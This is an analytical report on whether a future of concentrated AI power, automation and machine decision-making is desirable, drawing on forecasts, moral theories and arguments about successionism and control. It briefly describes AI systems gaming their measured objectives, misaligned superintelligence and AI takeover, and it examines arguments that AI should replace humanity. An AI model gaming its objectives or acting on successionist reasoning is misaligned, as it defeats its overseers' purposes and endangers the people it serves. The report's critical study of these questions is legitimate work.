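# Is an AI future of concentrated power, automation and machine decision-making desirable, and should it be steered toward or away from?

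## What is projected, and what judging it involves

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people use their minds to do, such as writing, planning and proving theorems. Many forecasts of its next few decades share three features. A few companies, states or people come to control the most capable systems (consolidation). Machines do most work, including mental work (automation). Machines also routinely make public decisions, meaning decisions that carry the authority of the state, from a single benefit claim to the content of a law (machine decision-making). This report calls these three strands together the trajectory.

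People tend to argue for or against this future as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, hold that very fast AI progress could bring longer healthy lives, material plenty and more competent government. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on the dangers, list concentrated power, mass unemployment and "enfeeblement", meaning people's growing dependence on AI for thinking they used to do themselves. Most items on both lists come more from one strand than from the others. Automation could bring plenty just as well if a thousand firms owned the machines, and concentrated power could bring tyranny without any unemployment. Governments have also begun to use AI agents, but the figures forecasters rely on concern concentrated power and automation.

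### Who holds the strongest models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day, and very few companies make them. In late October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came second with 55 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53 (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026). Four companies in two countries built those five models. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which top a similar index from the research group Epoch AI, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

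Even if only a few companies make advanced models, many people could have them. Moonshot promised to publish its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with enough hardware can run and alter a model whose weights are public. However, public rankings leave out models that companies keep private, so the front-runners' real lead may be larger than two points on an index. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in November that leading firms are developing models that some of their own employees think are too powerful ever to release.

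Computing power matters as much to consolidation as the models do. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates that the computation used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year. Staying at the front therefore takes more chips every year, which reduces the number of competitors, but reaching last year's level takes fewer, which lets others follow. Freely available model weights are also of little use without chips to run them on, so a world of open models could still be consolidated, with power held by those who control data centres and chip factories. For that reason, MacAskill and Moorhouse want these facilities spread across democratic countries.

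### How much work machines can do

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of automation, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes them. It then runs an AI agent, a model that can use tools and act over many steps, on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success as a function of the human time *t*:

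P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

The constants *a* and *b* differ from model to model. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve crosses one half, where b·log t equals a. It describes how hard a task the agent can manage. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

At the start of 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026) guessed in January that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, with Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly twelve hours, she thought her guess was much too low, although the margin of error on that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks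 with checkable answers, and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Cotra's January guess now looks rather good, though the comparison is loose because the two sets of tasks differ.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than a tenth in every variant, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller step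 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both look like a tenfold gain on the chart.

A 27-hour horizon is not equivalent to three days of an employee's work, for three reasons METR gives. Its human testers start each task without context, like a new hire; the tasks come from a few technical fields; and most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. The November tests support the last point. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

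Evidence from inside companies is similarly mixed. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of how long a task an agent can do with 80% reliability. The estimate extrapolated from METR's data was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the figure OpenAI had published about its own work, which was about twelve minutes, and 177 times Google's, which was about nine.

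An agent that finishes nearly half of all three-hour jobs may still fail one twelve-minute job in five. Those short failures can matter more for automation, because a firm can let an unreliable agent draft things that someone checks, but it can't remove the checker. Naam admits that the comparison has a weakness, since Anthropic has published much less about its internal work and its models may be ahead.

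### The forecasts and the dispute over them

The boldest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. It defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than do without AI ones. It also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. Such a system would be close to superintelligence, which is AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

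They reached the 2027 date by several routes:

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match current estimates of AI's effect on research | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line growth in "research taste", skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's chart of how far AI has automated its research tasks, extended forward | Late 2027 |
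| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work, extended forward | Mid-2028 |

The routes share evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Lifland and colleagues say the largest single influence on them was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had unusual access to the company. It estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was running at about twice the earlier pace, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up. METR discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had more than one plausible reading. If the true figure were at the low end of METR's range, Lifland and colleagues would have far less reason to be surprised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential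 RSI in 2027*, takes the assessment as confirmation of what the companies had been saying, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that some bottleneck could appear.

The group's dates also change a lot. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for a lesser milestone, the full automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported almost no change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and conceded that nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would amount to full automation. The jump to 2027 came three months later. The group deserves credit for changing its mind on new evidence, but a date that has moved this much in one year deserves a wide margin of error.

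The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the other side in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its very large effects to arrive over decades, because organisations, laws and habits have to change before a new capability is of much use. Kapoor's comments on METR's November results were consistent with this view. Newsroom America reported that he welcomed the more open-ended tests, was not surprised that models fell short on them, and said much more work was needed.

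Much of the disagreement is about how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. AI companies can train a model on mathematics or code by rewarding answers that a program marks as correct. This is harder for choosing a research direction, where success may take months to show and people may still dispute it. Lifland and colleagues expect models' research taste to keep improving anyway, and expect this to speed up all later progress. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept a great deal of progress in the laboratory and still expect the rest of the economy to change slowly. For now the evidence seems to favour Lifland and colleagues on speed inside the AI companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor on ordinary work. That could change quickly, since Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks as well.

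Nearly all these forecasts are about automation, particularly the automation of AI research. Linking them to concentrated power or machine decision-making takes further argument. A company whose AI does its research might pull away from its rivals, which would concentrate power. Rapid progress could also leave people less time to make decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year while AI's grows hundreds of times faster, so that once AI's share is large, a century of technical progress could fit into a decade. If the twentieth century had moved at that pace, they write, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Officials in such a world would be under heavy pressure to let machines decide, whether or not they approved of it in principle.

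### How the strands come apart

Pressure is not necessity, and it is easy to describe worlds that have one strand without another.

Suppose that good models are free to copy and chips are cheap. Every town owns machines that farm, build, nurse and keep the accounts, and nobody needs a job. Automation is complete, but power is hardly concentrated. Objections about tyranny barely apply to this world, while worries about idleness and lost purpose apply in full.

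Suppose one government holds the only frontier model and uses it only for military planning. Hospitals, schools and courts still run as they did in 2020, with people in every job. Power is extremely concentrated, but little work is automated, so someone worried only about job losses would have no reason to object.

A machine could decide every claim in a benefits office and still be under firm elected control if Parliament wrote the rules it applies, a minister answered for the results, any claimant could demand a human hearing, and a simple majority could switch it off. The office would be quite different if the machine drafted its own rules and no one working there could understand them.

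An argument about one of these worlds may therefore not apply to another. For example, the claim that AI will make us rich supports automation but doesn't justify letting four companies own it.

### Alignment, delegation and handover

Much writing on AI treats one technical problem, alignment, as the one that decides everything. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what it is meant to pursue. Grey and Segerie describe how alignment can fail even when the developers mean well. For example, a system may score highly on the measure its developers chose while defeating the purpose behind it. A misaligned superintelligence could be a catastrophe no matter who owned it or what work it did.

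Solving alignment would still leave most of this question open. A system can be perfectly aligned with its owner, and an owner with a perfectly obedient superintelligence is what people who fear concentrated power have in mind. MacAskill and Moorhouse count takeover by the humans who control such a system as a separate danger from takeover by the system itself. Grey and Segerie point out that mass unemployment and enfeeblement can also happen without a misbehaving machine.

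It also matters how much authority people give up. Delegation means letting a machine perform a task or decide a case while people keep the power to take the task back. For example, OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Handover means deliberately giving AI lasting authority over the direction of society. A city council delegates when it lets a program time the traffic lights, but it would be handing over authority if it adopted a charter under which no future council could overrule the program on anything.

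Real proposals can be hard to classify as delegation or handover. In a report on a wider dispute among AI executives over handover, Mills writes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said "life-critical" decisions should go to AI once it far surpasses people, but that people should stay in charge of many other decisions even where they decide worse. The first remark describes delegation if a hospital or a parliament can reverse the arrangement later. The arrangement is at least partway to a handover if the law forbids reversing it, or if the law allows it but no doctor remembers how to do the work.

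### Four questions

Disputes about the trajectory usually conflate what will happen, whether it would be good, whether anyone can change it without giving up too much, and who has the right to decide. Forecasts address only what will happen. The original scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), states that it "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its aim is accuracy.

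In later work, Lifland and colleagues conclude that the industry should urgently pause or slow down. The 2027 date alone does not support that conclusion. It also depends on the claims that companies are not on track to align such a system, that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be disastrous, and that the losses from slowing down would be smaller than those from going on. Dates explain little of the difference between this position and others. Someone who accepted the date and thought alignment was nearly solved could just as reasonably want to go faster, to get the cures sooner. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028 and expects large benefits from it, yet writes that letting AI rapidly improve itself is not necessarily an outcome to pursue.

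A forecast also cannot show that steering, deliberate action to make one course more likely than another, would fail. The AI Futures Project's dates hold only if there is no "substantial deliberate slowdown", so they cannot prove that trying to slow down is pointless. The common claim that the course is inevitable needs separate evidence about rivals, enforcement and cost. Timing does affect how long governments have to act. They have months if Lifland and colleagues are right, but decades, with time to learn from mistakes, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

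Being good at predicting AI doesn't give someone the right to choose the future for everyone else, just as being good at predicting elections doesn't give a pollster extra votes. OpenAI writes that advanced AI "must be democratically governed", but its own employees currently decide whether to scale, pause or release its systems.

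## Standards for judging a long-run future

People who agree on every forecast can still disagree about whether the trajectory would be good, because they have different standards for what makes a future good. To compare those standards, suppose that in 2100 ten billion people live long, healthy and comfortable lives, and nobody has fought a war for decades. Machines do all the necessary work. They also make every public decision, from parking fines to the constitution, and no election, court or minister can overrule them. Otherwise people speak, worship, marry and travel as they like, and all draw the same income. Nine in ten say in polls that they are content. The machines reliably look after people, as their makers intended. The company that built them put them in charge during an emergency, without a vote.

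### Six standards for one world

Welfare means how well a life goes for the person living it. *No Easy Eutopia* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, Forethought, 2025) sets out the three main accounts. On the hedonist account, only good and bad experiences matter. On the objective list account, things like knowledge, friendship and beauty matter too. On the third, welfare is getting what you want. At present all three support similar choices, since money, health and schooling help on any of them. They would support different choices if technology could produce bliss directly. A hedonist might admire a world of blissful minds that know nothing and love no one, while an objective list theorist would think it had lost nearly everything of value.

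A separate problem is how to add up welfare. On the total view, a population's value is the sum of its members' welfare. On a critical-level view, each life adds only the amount by which its welfare exceeds some positive level *c*, and lives below *c* reduce the total. If one population has ten billion people at a welfare of 90 each and another has a hundred billion at 20 each, the total view favours the larger one, by 2,000 billion to 900 billion. A critical-level view with *c* at 15 favours the smaller one, by 750 billion to 500 billion. The machine-run world does well on both views, but someone who holds the total view may think its population far too small.

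The total is also the same whether everyone is at 90 or half are at 100 and half at 80. People who care about distribution prefer the first, either because they think inequality is bad in itself or because they think a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off. For them, much depends on how badly off the discontented tenth are, because a billion desperate people would spoil this world and a little boredom hardly would.

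Satisfying preferences can be a separate standard, because people want things beyond a good life for themselves, such as the survival of their religion or government by humans. The contentment of nine in ten people seems to count strongly in this world's favor, but people alive now might strongly want to prevent that world, and it isn't obvious why only the preferences of people in 2100 should count. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that future people could also become content with mediocre circumstances by engineering their own and their children's wants. Some philosophers therefore count only informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew the facts and thought clearly, but polls can't measure these directly.

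Freedom, in its simplest sense, is the absence of interference. A right is a claim that others must respect even when violating it would do more good overall. The people of 2100 face less interference than most people do today, but they have lost all their political rights. On one account of freedom, they are not free at all because they live under domination, meaning that the machines could interfere with them at will, even if they never do.

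Citizens have equal standing when none ranks above another and each has the same say in common affairs. In this future, nobody outranks anybody, a condition that most democracies with rich donors fail to meet. But people have an equal say only in the sense that none of them has any, like pupils in a classroom. If the company's directors had kept a private way to instruct the machines, even this equality would be gone.

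Human excellence is the development and use of people's highest capacities, such as understanding, artistic skill, courage and practical judgement. It differs from welfare because an excellent life can be hard. People in the machine-run world can still climb mountains and compose quartets, but nobody finds a cure that the machines have not already found, or is responsible for a city. How serious this loss is depends partly on whether necessary work has value beyond what it produces.

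By the standard of fair procedure, a future is acceptable only if people reached it, and make decisions in it, through a process that gives everyone affected a proper say. This world fails because the company asked nobody. A referendum beforehand would have made the route to this world fair without changing daily life in 2100, but it would not have fixed how the machines make decisions afterwards. That is a question of their legitimacy, meaning their right to make binding decisions for others.

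A hedonist and a democrat could therefore agree on every fact about this world, including how competent the machines are, and still disagree about whether to build it.

### Why a near-best future may be a narrow target

Most people would accept that the machine-run world could be better, but MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that even futures which look wonderful would probably fall far short of the best that humanity could achieve. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people can do almost anything they like as long as they don't harm others, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. They think even this could miss most of the available value.

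MacAskill and Moorhouse measure a future's value on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is 1. They define the values in between by gambles, so a future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. A "mostly-great" future scores at least 0.5, and a near-best future, or "eutopia", at least 0.9. Someone who scores the common-sense utopia at 0.3 should therefore prefer a 60% chance of eutopia, with a 40% chance of extinction, to having that utopia for certain. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this does not seem intuitively obvious.

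MacAskill and Moorhouse argue partly from history. Since the beginning of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjection of women and cruel punishment, and even the victims often did not see that these were wrong. They think factory farming, in which tens of billions of animals live in misery each year, may be a present-day example.

A rich society could make errors on the same scale. Suppose the future contains vast numbers of digital minds that can be better or worse off. If the law treats them as software that people own, most beings may live far worse lives than they could have. If the law gives each of them a vote, they may soon outnumber humans and run everything, which would be a disaster if human values are distinctively important. Doing nothing may also be a grave error on some reasonable view.

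To show how one error could cost so much, MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the value of the future as a product of several factors:

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_N

Each *x* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a society gets one thing right, such as the treatment of digital minds, the size of the population or the variety of lives. V is the product of these N factors. If each factor is equally likely to take any value and is independent of the others, the average value of V is 1/2^N, or about 0.03 with five factors. In that five-factor case, three quarters of futures score below 0.034, and only one in a thousand scores above about 0.48. If four factors are at 0.9 and one is at 0.1, their average is 0.74 but their product is about 0.07. They compare this to a person whose life goes well in every way except for severe chronic pain.

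The comparison works for pain because pain spoils other things, but it is less convincing for variety. A world of happy, free but rather similar people would be worse than a more varied one, but few would say it had lost nine tenths of its value. If the factors are added instead of multiplied, the future with one bad factor still scores 0.74. A society careful enough to treat digital minds well would probably be careful about other things too, so the factors are probably not independent. If all five always rose and fell together, the average product would be 1/6, more than five times the average for independent factors.

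MacAskill and Moorhouse also make a more general argument that doesn't rely on the product. If value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well, an ideal society filling only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Alternatively, there may be a ceiling on how much value humanity can add. If goods and bads are totalled separately, each with its own ceiling, turning as little as one part in 10²² of the resources to bad ends could keep the future below 0.5. A wide range of futures would be near-best only if bads were subtracted from goods before the ceiling was applied. But then a tiny shift in the balance between enormous goods and enormous evils could turn a worthless future into a near-best one, which they find implausible.

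This argument applies only to moral views that can rank every pair of gambles and obey the usual axioms of expected value. Someone who thinks that no amount of bliss can offset a violated right may not have such a ranking, in which case "10% of the best feasible future" has no clear meaning for them.

Even if the target is narrow, people might still hit it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares this to powered flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. So the claim that eutopia is unlikely also needs evidence that future people won't aim at it, or will aim badly.

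### Survival multiplied by flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the series to which both essays belong, draws a conclusion about priorities. Let S be the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe that destroys nearly all future value, and F the average value of the future if it does. The expected value of the future is S × F. MacAskill's illustrative figures, which are close to his own views, are 80% for S and 10% for F:

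- As things stand: 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08
- With no risk of extinction or similar catastrophe: 1.00 × 0.10 = 0.10
- With flourishing raised to 12.5%: 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.10

Improving the quality of the future by 2.5 percentage points is therefore worth as much as removing the whole 20% risk. Making flourishing perfect would add 0.72, which is 36 times the gain from making survival certain. Flourishing has more room for improvement whenever F is lower than S. Someone who thinks survival would bring a future 90% as good as possible would use the same formula and find that survival has more room for improvement. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that a very good future is a narrow target that people will probably miss.

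A low F can easily mislead. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* observed that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one may sound barren but could be vastly better than today's world, and that all its joy and freedom would be real.

The sum also leaves out people's special duties to those now alive, who would die in a catastrophe. MacAskill accepts that such duties generally favour work on survival. He thinks the strongest objection is practical, because it is unclear how anyone today could raise F at all. That seems right, since governments know roughly how to make a pandemic less likely, but nobody has a tested method for making the next million years 2.5 points better.

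A more serious gap is the treatment of futures that are worse than nothing. MacAskill says the series generally deals with making good futures better, although he thinks the risk of astronomical suffering deserves to be taken seriously. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a surviving civilisation is worth 0.1 and a 5% chance that it is worth −1. F is then 0.045, less than half of 0.1. If the bad case is worth −10, F is about −0.4, and making survival more likely makes the expected future worse. MacAskill replies that suffering should weigh perhaps four to ten times as much as happiness and that people will create evils less often than they miss opportunities. Both are personal estimates, and whether F is positive or negative can depend on them.

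MacAskill also sets aside whether a great future must come about through a just or legitimate process. If it must, the company that seized control for everyone's benefit could raise F and still have acted unacceptably.

### Whose good counts

MacAskill and Moorhouse define extinction as the human population falling to zero without a morally valuable successor. They would not count the replacement of every human by AIs as extinction if the AIs' existence had enough value. Successionists think such a replacement would be acceptable, and some would welcome it.

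The view has a small but well-connected following. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor", where former congressman Brad Carson dissented, asking for AI to be just a tool. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, as saying that succession is inevitable and that people should not resist it. Elon Musk has come closer to this position over time. In 2014 he hoped that humanity was not just the "biological boot loader" for superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main one. In an October 2026 post, he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Many readers took this as an endorsement of replacement, but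 he didn't say in the post that humans must disappear, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that he still has concerns about AI safety.

Ginevra Lily Davis, an editor at the magazine Arena, makes a much fuller case in Arena's *The Silicon Man*. It has roughly four steps:

1. Creating superintelligence will have a larger effect on the universe than anything else humans do.
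2. Things that nobody designed can still have a purpose, as a finch's curved beak is for cracking nuts. Humanity's purpose is to build superintelligence.
3. People should embrace a purpose only if it is good. Davis borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick: if humans learned that aliens had bred them for food, they would not accept this as the meaning of life.
4. Superintelligence is worth the bet. If real goodness exists, a greater mind should be able to find it, and if nothing matters, people lose nothing of value when it replaces them.

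The argument depends on its fourth step, which has two flaws. First, a mind can know what is good without caring about it, as some very intelligent criminals do. Second, the step poses a false choice between cosmic goodness and nothing mattering. MacAskill points out that people who reject objective moral facts can still care how the future goes. A father who thinks morality is a human invention would still lose something if his daughter died. Davis recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known writers on AI danger, made a similar bet as a teenager and later abandoned it.

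Davis compares humans building AI to the immigrants who came through Ellis Island and gave up their old culture for their children's sake. But those immigrants chose to go, their children did not replace them by force, and nobody emigrated on behalf of the whole world. Davis also argues that something better than humans could exist, because humans are not the kindest or happiest creatures possible. That is true, but parents don't consider the possibility of a kinder child a reason to exchange their own.

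The strength of these replies depends on the standard used. Someone who counts only total welfare would not object in principle to replacing people with happier successors, but would need to know whether the successors feel anything. Davis imagines aliens finding only AIs at work on Dyson spheres, structures that capture a star's energy. If those AIs have no experiences, a hedonist should count their civilisation as worth zero. On a person-affecting view, benefits matter only for those who already exist or will exist anyway, so creating happier successors cannot make up for the loss of the people they replace.

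A more direct reply is based on rights and fair procedure. Successionists haven't shown that they have anything close to general consent. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) says that about 8.3 billion people, meaning everyone, don't want AI or other digital beings to take over, though this is rhetoric and not a survey result. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) raises the same problem of consent about futures in which people survive but no longer govern themselves.

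Torres (2026) also argues, in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, that the word "successionism" hides a larger group: the many technologists who reject replacement by alien machines but want transformed humans, such as minds uploaded to computers, to take over from the biological species. Whether that would be survival depends on whether an upload is the same person as the original, and a future full of uploads could look like continued life to one observer and mass death to another.

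*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that successionism appeals to people who build a technology they fear because they need a story in which they are heroes. This may well be true of some engineers, but it doesn't refute successionism, since humans have an equally obvious motive for thinking that humans should last. The case against replacing people also gives no reason to ignore AIs' interests. If some AIs can suffer, their suffering could count alongside people's without AIs replacing anyone.

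### Testing for bias toward the present

A dislike of machine rule might rest mostly on attachment to the status quo. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, offer a way to check. They cite a study of two groups of California electricity customers, one with reliable service and one with poor service. Researchers offered each group six combinations of reliability and price, including the one it already had. About 60% of the group with reliable service kept it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable option. In the other group, about 58% kept the poor service, and 5.8% chose the reliable one. Differences in taste alone are unlikely to explain why most of each group preferred what it already had.

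The reversal test applies to any quantity that could go up or down. If someone thinks that an increase and a decrease would both have bad results overall, they need to explain why the present level is the best one nearby. Most levels are not, so without an explanation it is reasonable to suspect status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord used the test to defend safe ways of raising human intelligence.

The reversal test could be applied to the share of public decisions that machines make. A critic who opposes raising that share should consider whether to lower it, perhaps by having clerks calculate every tax bill by hand and police officers judge every car's speed by eye. Some critics would gladly lower it somewhat, and they pass the test. A critic who opposes both changes has to explain why today's share is about right.

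A second version, which Bostrom and Ord call the double reversal test, deals with transition costs. Suppose half of a town's benefits officers fall ill, and the town installs a program to keep claims moving as quickly as before. When the officers return a year later, the town can settle claims faster than ever. If scrapping the program would then be foolish, the town had a reason to install it before anyone fell ill. The person making this judgment has already taken the transition costs into account.

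Critics of machine decisions have several good answers to the reversal test. The share of decisions made by machines is not really one quantity, because the decisions differ in kind. A sensible person may want more speed cameras but no machine writing the constitution. The present share may also be no accident, if officials have already put machines where they work well. Bostrom and Ord concede that the test is weaker for large changes, and the change from today's offices to the world of 2100 would be very large. They also concede that some things really are best at their present level. For example, giving one citizen two votes or none would damage equality, so preferring one vote each is not a bias. Clarke (2020), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test needs modifying and that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way to meet its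 burden of proof.

Above all, the test concerns consequences. The returning officers' town might switch the program off because its citizens believe a person should be accountable for each refused claim, however quickly the program processes claims. That may be a mistake, but comparing higher and lower levels cannot show this.

### Judging without knowing the right standard

Few people are certain which standard is correct. An obvious response is to give each moral view a weight equal to one's confidence in it and take the average. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with three views that differ only in whether value has limits:

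| View of value | Worst future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Limited above only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Limited above and below | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

With equal confidence in all three, the common-sense utopia averages about 0.53. A cautious plan might give a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, 5% of the best future and 5% of extinction. An ambitious plan might give a 70% chance of the best future, 20% of extinction and 10% of the worst future. The cautious plan also averages about 0.53, while the ambitious one averages about −333, almost entirely because of the −10,000 score for the worst future.

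These numbers depend on the arbitrary choice to give the gap between extinction and the best future the same size on every view. If the views are rescaled so that a typical spread of outcomes matters equally on each, the cautious plan comes out slightly ahead. If the views are compared in pairs, using a good or an evil on which both agree, the ambitious plan comes out much better. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the first method because they think it has an absurd implication. In the 1920s astronomers learned that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under that method, this news should have made people give the view without limits less than a billionth of its former weight. MacAskill and Moorhouse draw no firm conclusion about which plan is better.

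Comparing welfare with fair procedure is harder still, because there is no agreed way to weigh a year of healthy life against a vote. It is often more useful to look for changes that make a future better by several standards and little worse by the others. In the machine-run world, one such change would be to give citizens a working power to overrule the machines by referendum. This would restore a political right, give people an equal say that is worth having, and give them some practice in judgement. Welfare would fall only if voters used the power badly. MacAskill has a similar aim. He thinks people today have almost no idea what the best future would look like, so he wants a "viatopia", a society able to steer itself toward near-best outcomes whatever those turn out to be. Someone nearly certain that only welfare matters could still reject the referendum, but they would also have to trust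 machines that nobody could later correct.

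## Should control over AI be concentrated or spread out?

Power today is unequal but still widely spread. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a page by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, more than two billion people can vote out their governments, the richest country accounts for at most a quarter of the world economy, and the largest company takes in less than 1% of it. At the other extreme is a singleton, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his 2006 essay *What is a Singleton?* for a single decision-making body at the highest level that can prevent any challenge to its rule. A singleton could be a dictator, an elected world government, a superintelligent machine, or a set of global rules that nobody can break, so an argument for a singleton does not by itself justify giving one company or president final control.

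### The case for a single controller

The first premise is that concentrating control ends races. Suppose two companies can each be careful or hurry. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 3. If both hurry, each gets 1. If only one hurries, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by hurrying whatever its rival does, because 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0, so both hurry and get 1 instead of 3. A single owner of both companies would choose care.

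Many people inside the industry think they are in this position. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. But they asked for international tools to set the pace, not a single owner. In the example, a penalty of 2 for hurrying would make care the better choice for both companies without merging them. Concentration also ends a race only after someone has won it, and competitors have more reason to take risks if the winner gets everything.

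The second premise is that a single controller can enforce safety rules. If ten companies can build a dangerous system, a rule protects people only if all ten obey it. A single controller could require tests everywhere, but nobody could make it follow its own rules. An agreement that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 has a similar weakness, although it involves several companies. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the agreement is only "morally binding", puts each company's board in charge of auditing the company, and names no official body that companies must report to or that could punish them.

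The third premise is the most serious. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and an electric current. Some people would have done it, and cities might not have survived. He hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, and nobody can reliably stop states. Bostrom does not claim to know that the hypothesis is true.

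Simple arithmetic shows why numbers matter so much here. If *N* people can each use such a weapon, and each independently has a chance *p* of doing so, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If *p*, the chance that any one holder causes disaster, is one in a million, the risk of disaster is 0.1% with a thousand holders and 63% with a million. With ten million, disaster is nearly certain, even though almost all of them are harmless.

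This is a good argument for keeping some capabilities out of most people's hands, but a weaker one for a singleton. States could instead each police their own territory and inspect one another's, provided that none shelters people who break the rules. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons, but objects to concluding that a few private companies should decide who may work at the frontier and which research they may do. Somebody would also have to run extreme surveillance, and Bostrom acknowledges that it could make tyranny easier.

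### Should the careful developers race ahead?

Some people who would prefer no race to build AI think that, if there is one, the most careful company should win it. The blogger Scott Alexander defended this position in *Against SURA* in autumn 2026. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is the view that companies, employees and countries that think AI might kill everyone should immediately stop building it and tell the public why, whatever their rivals do.

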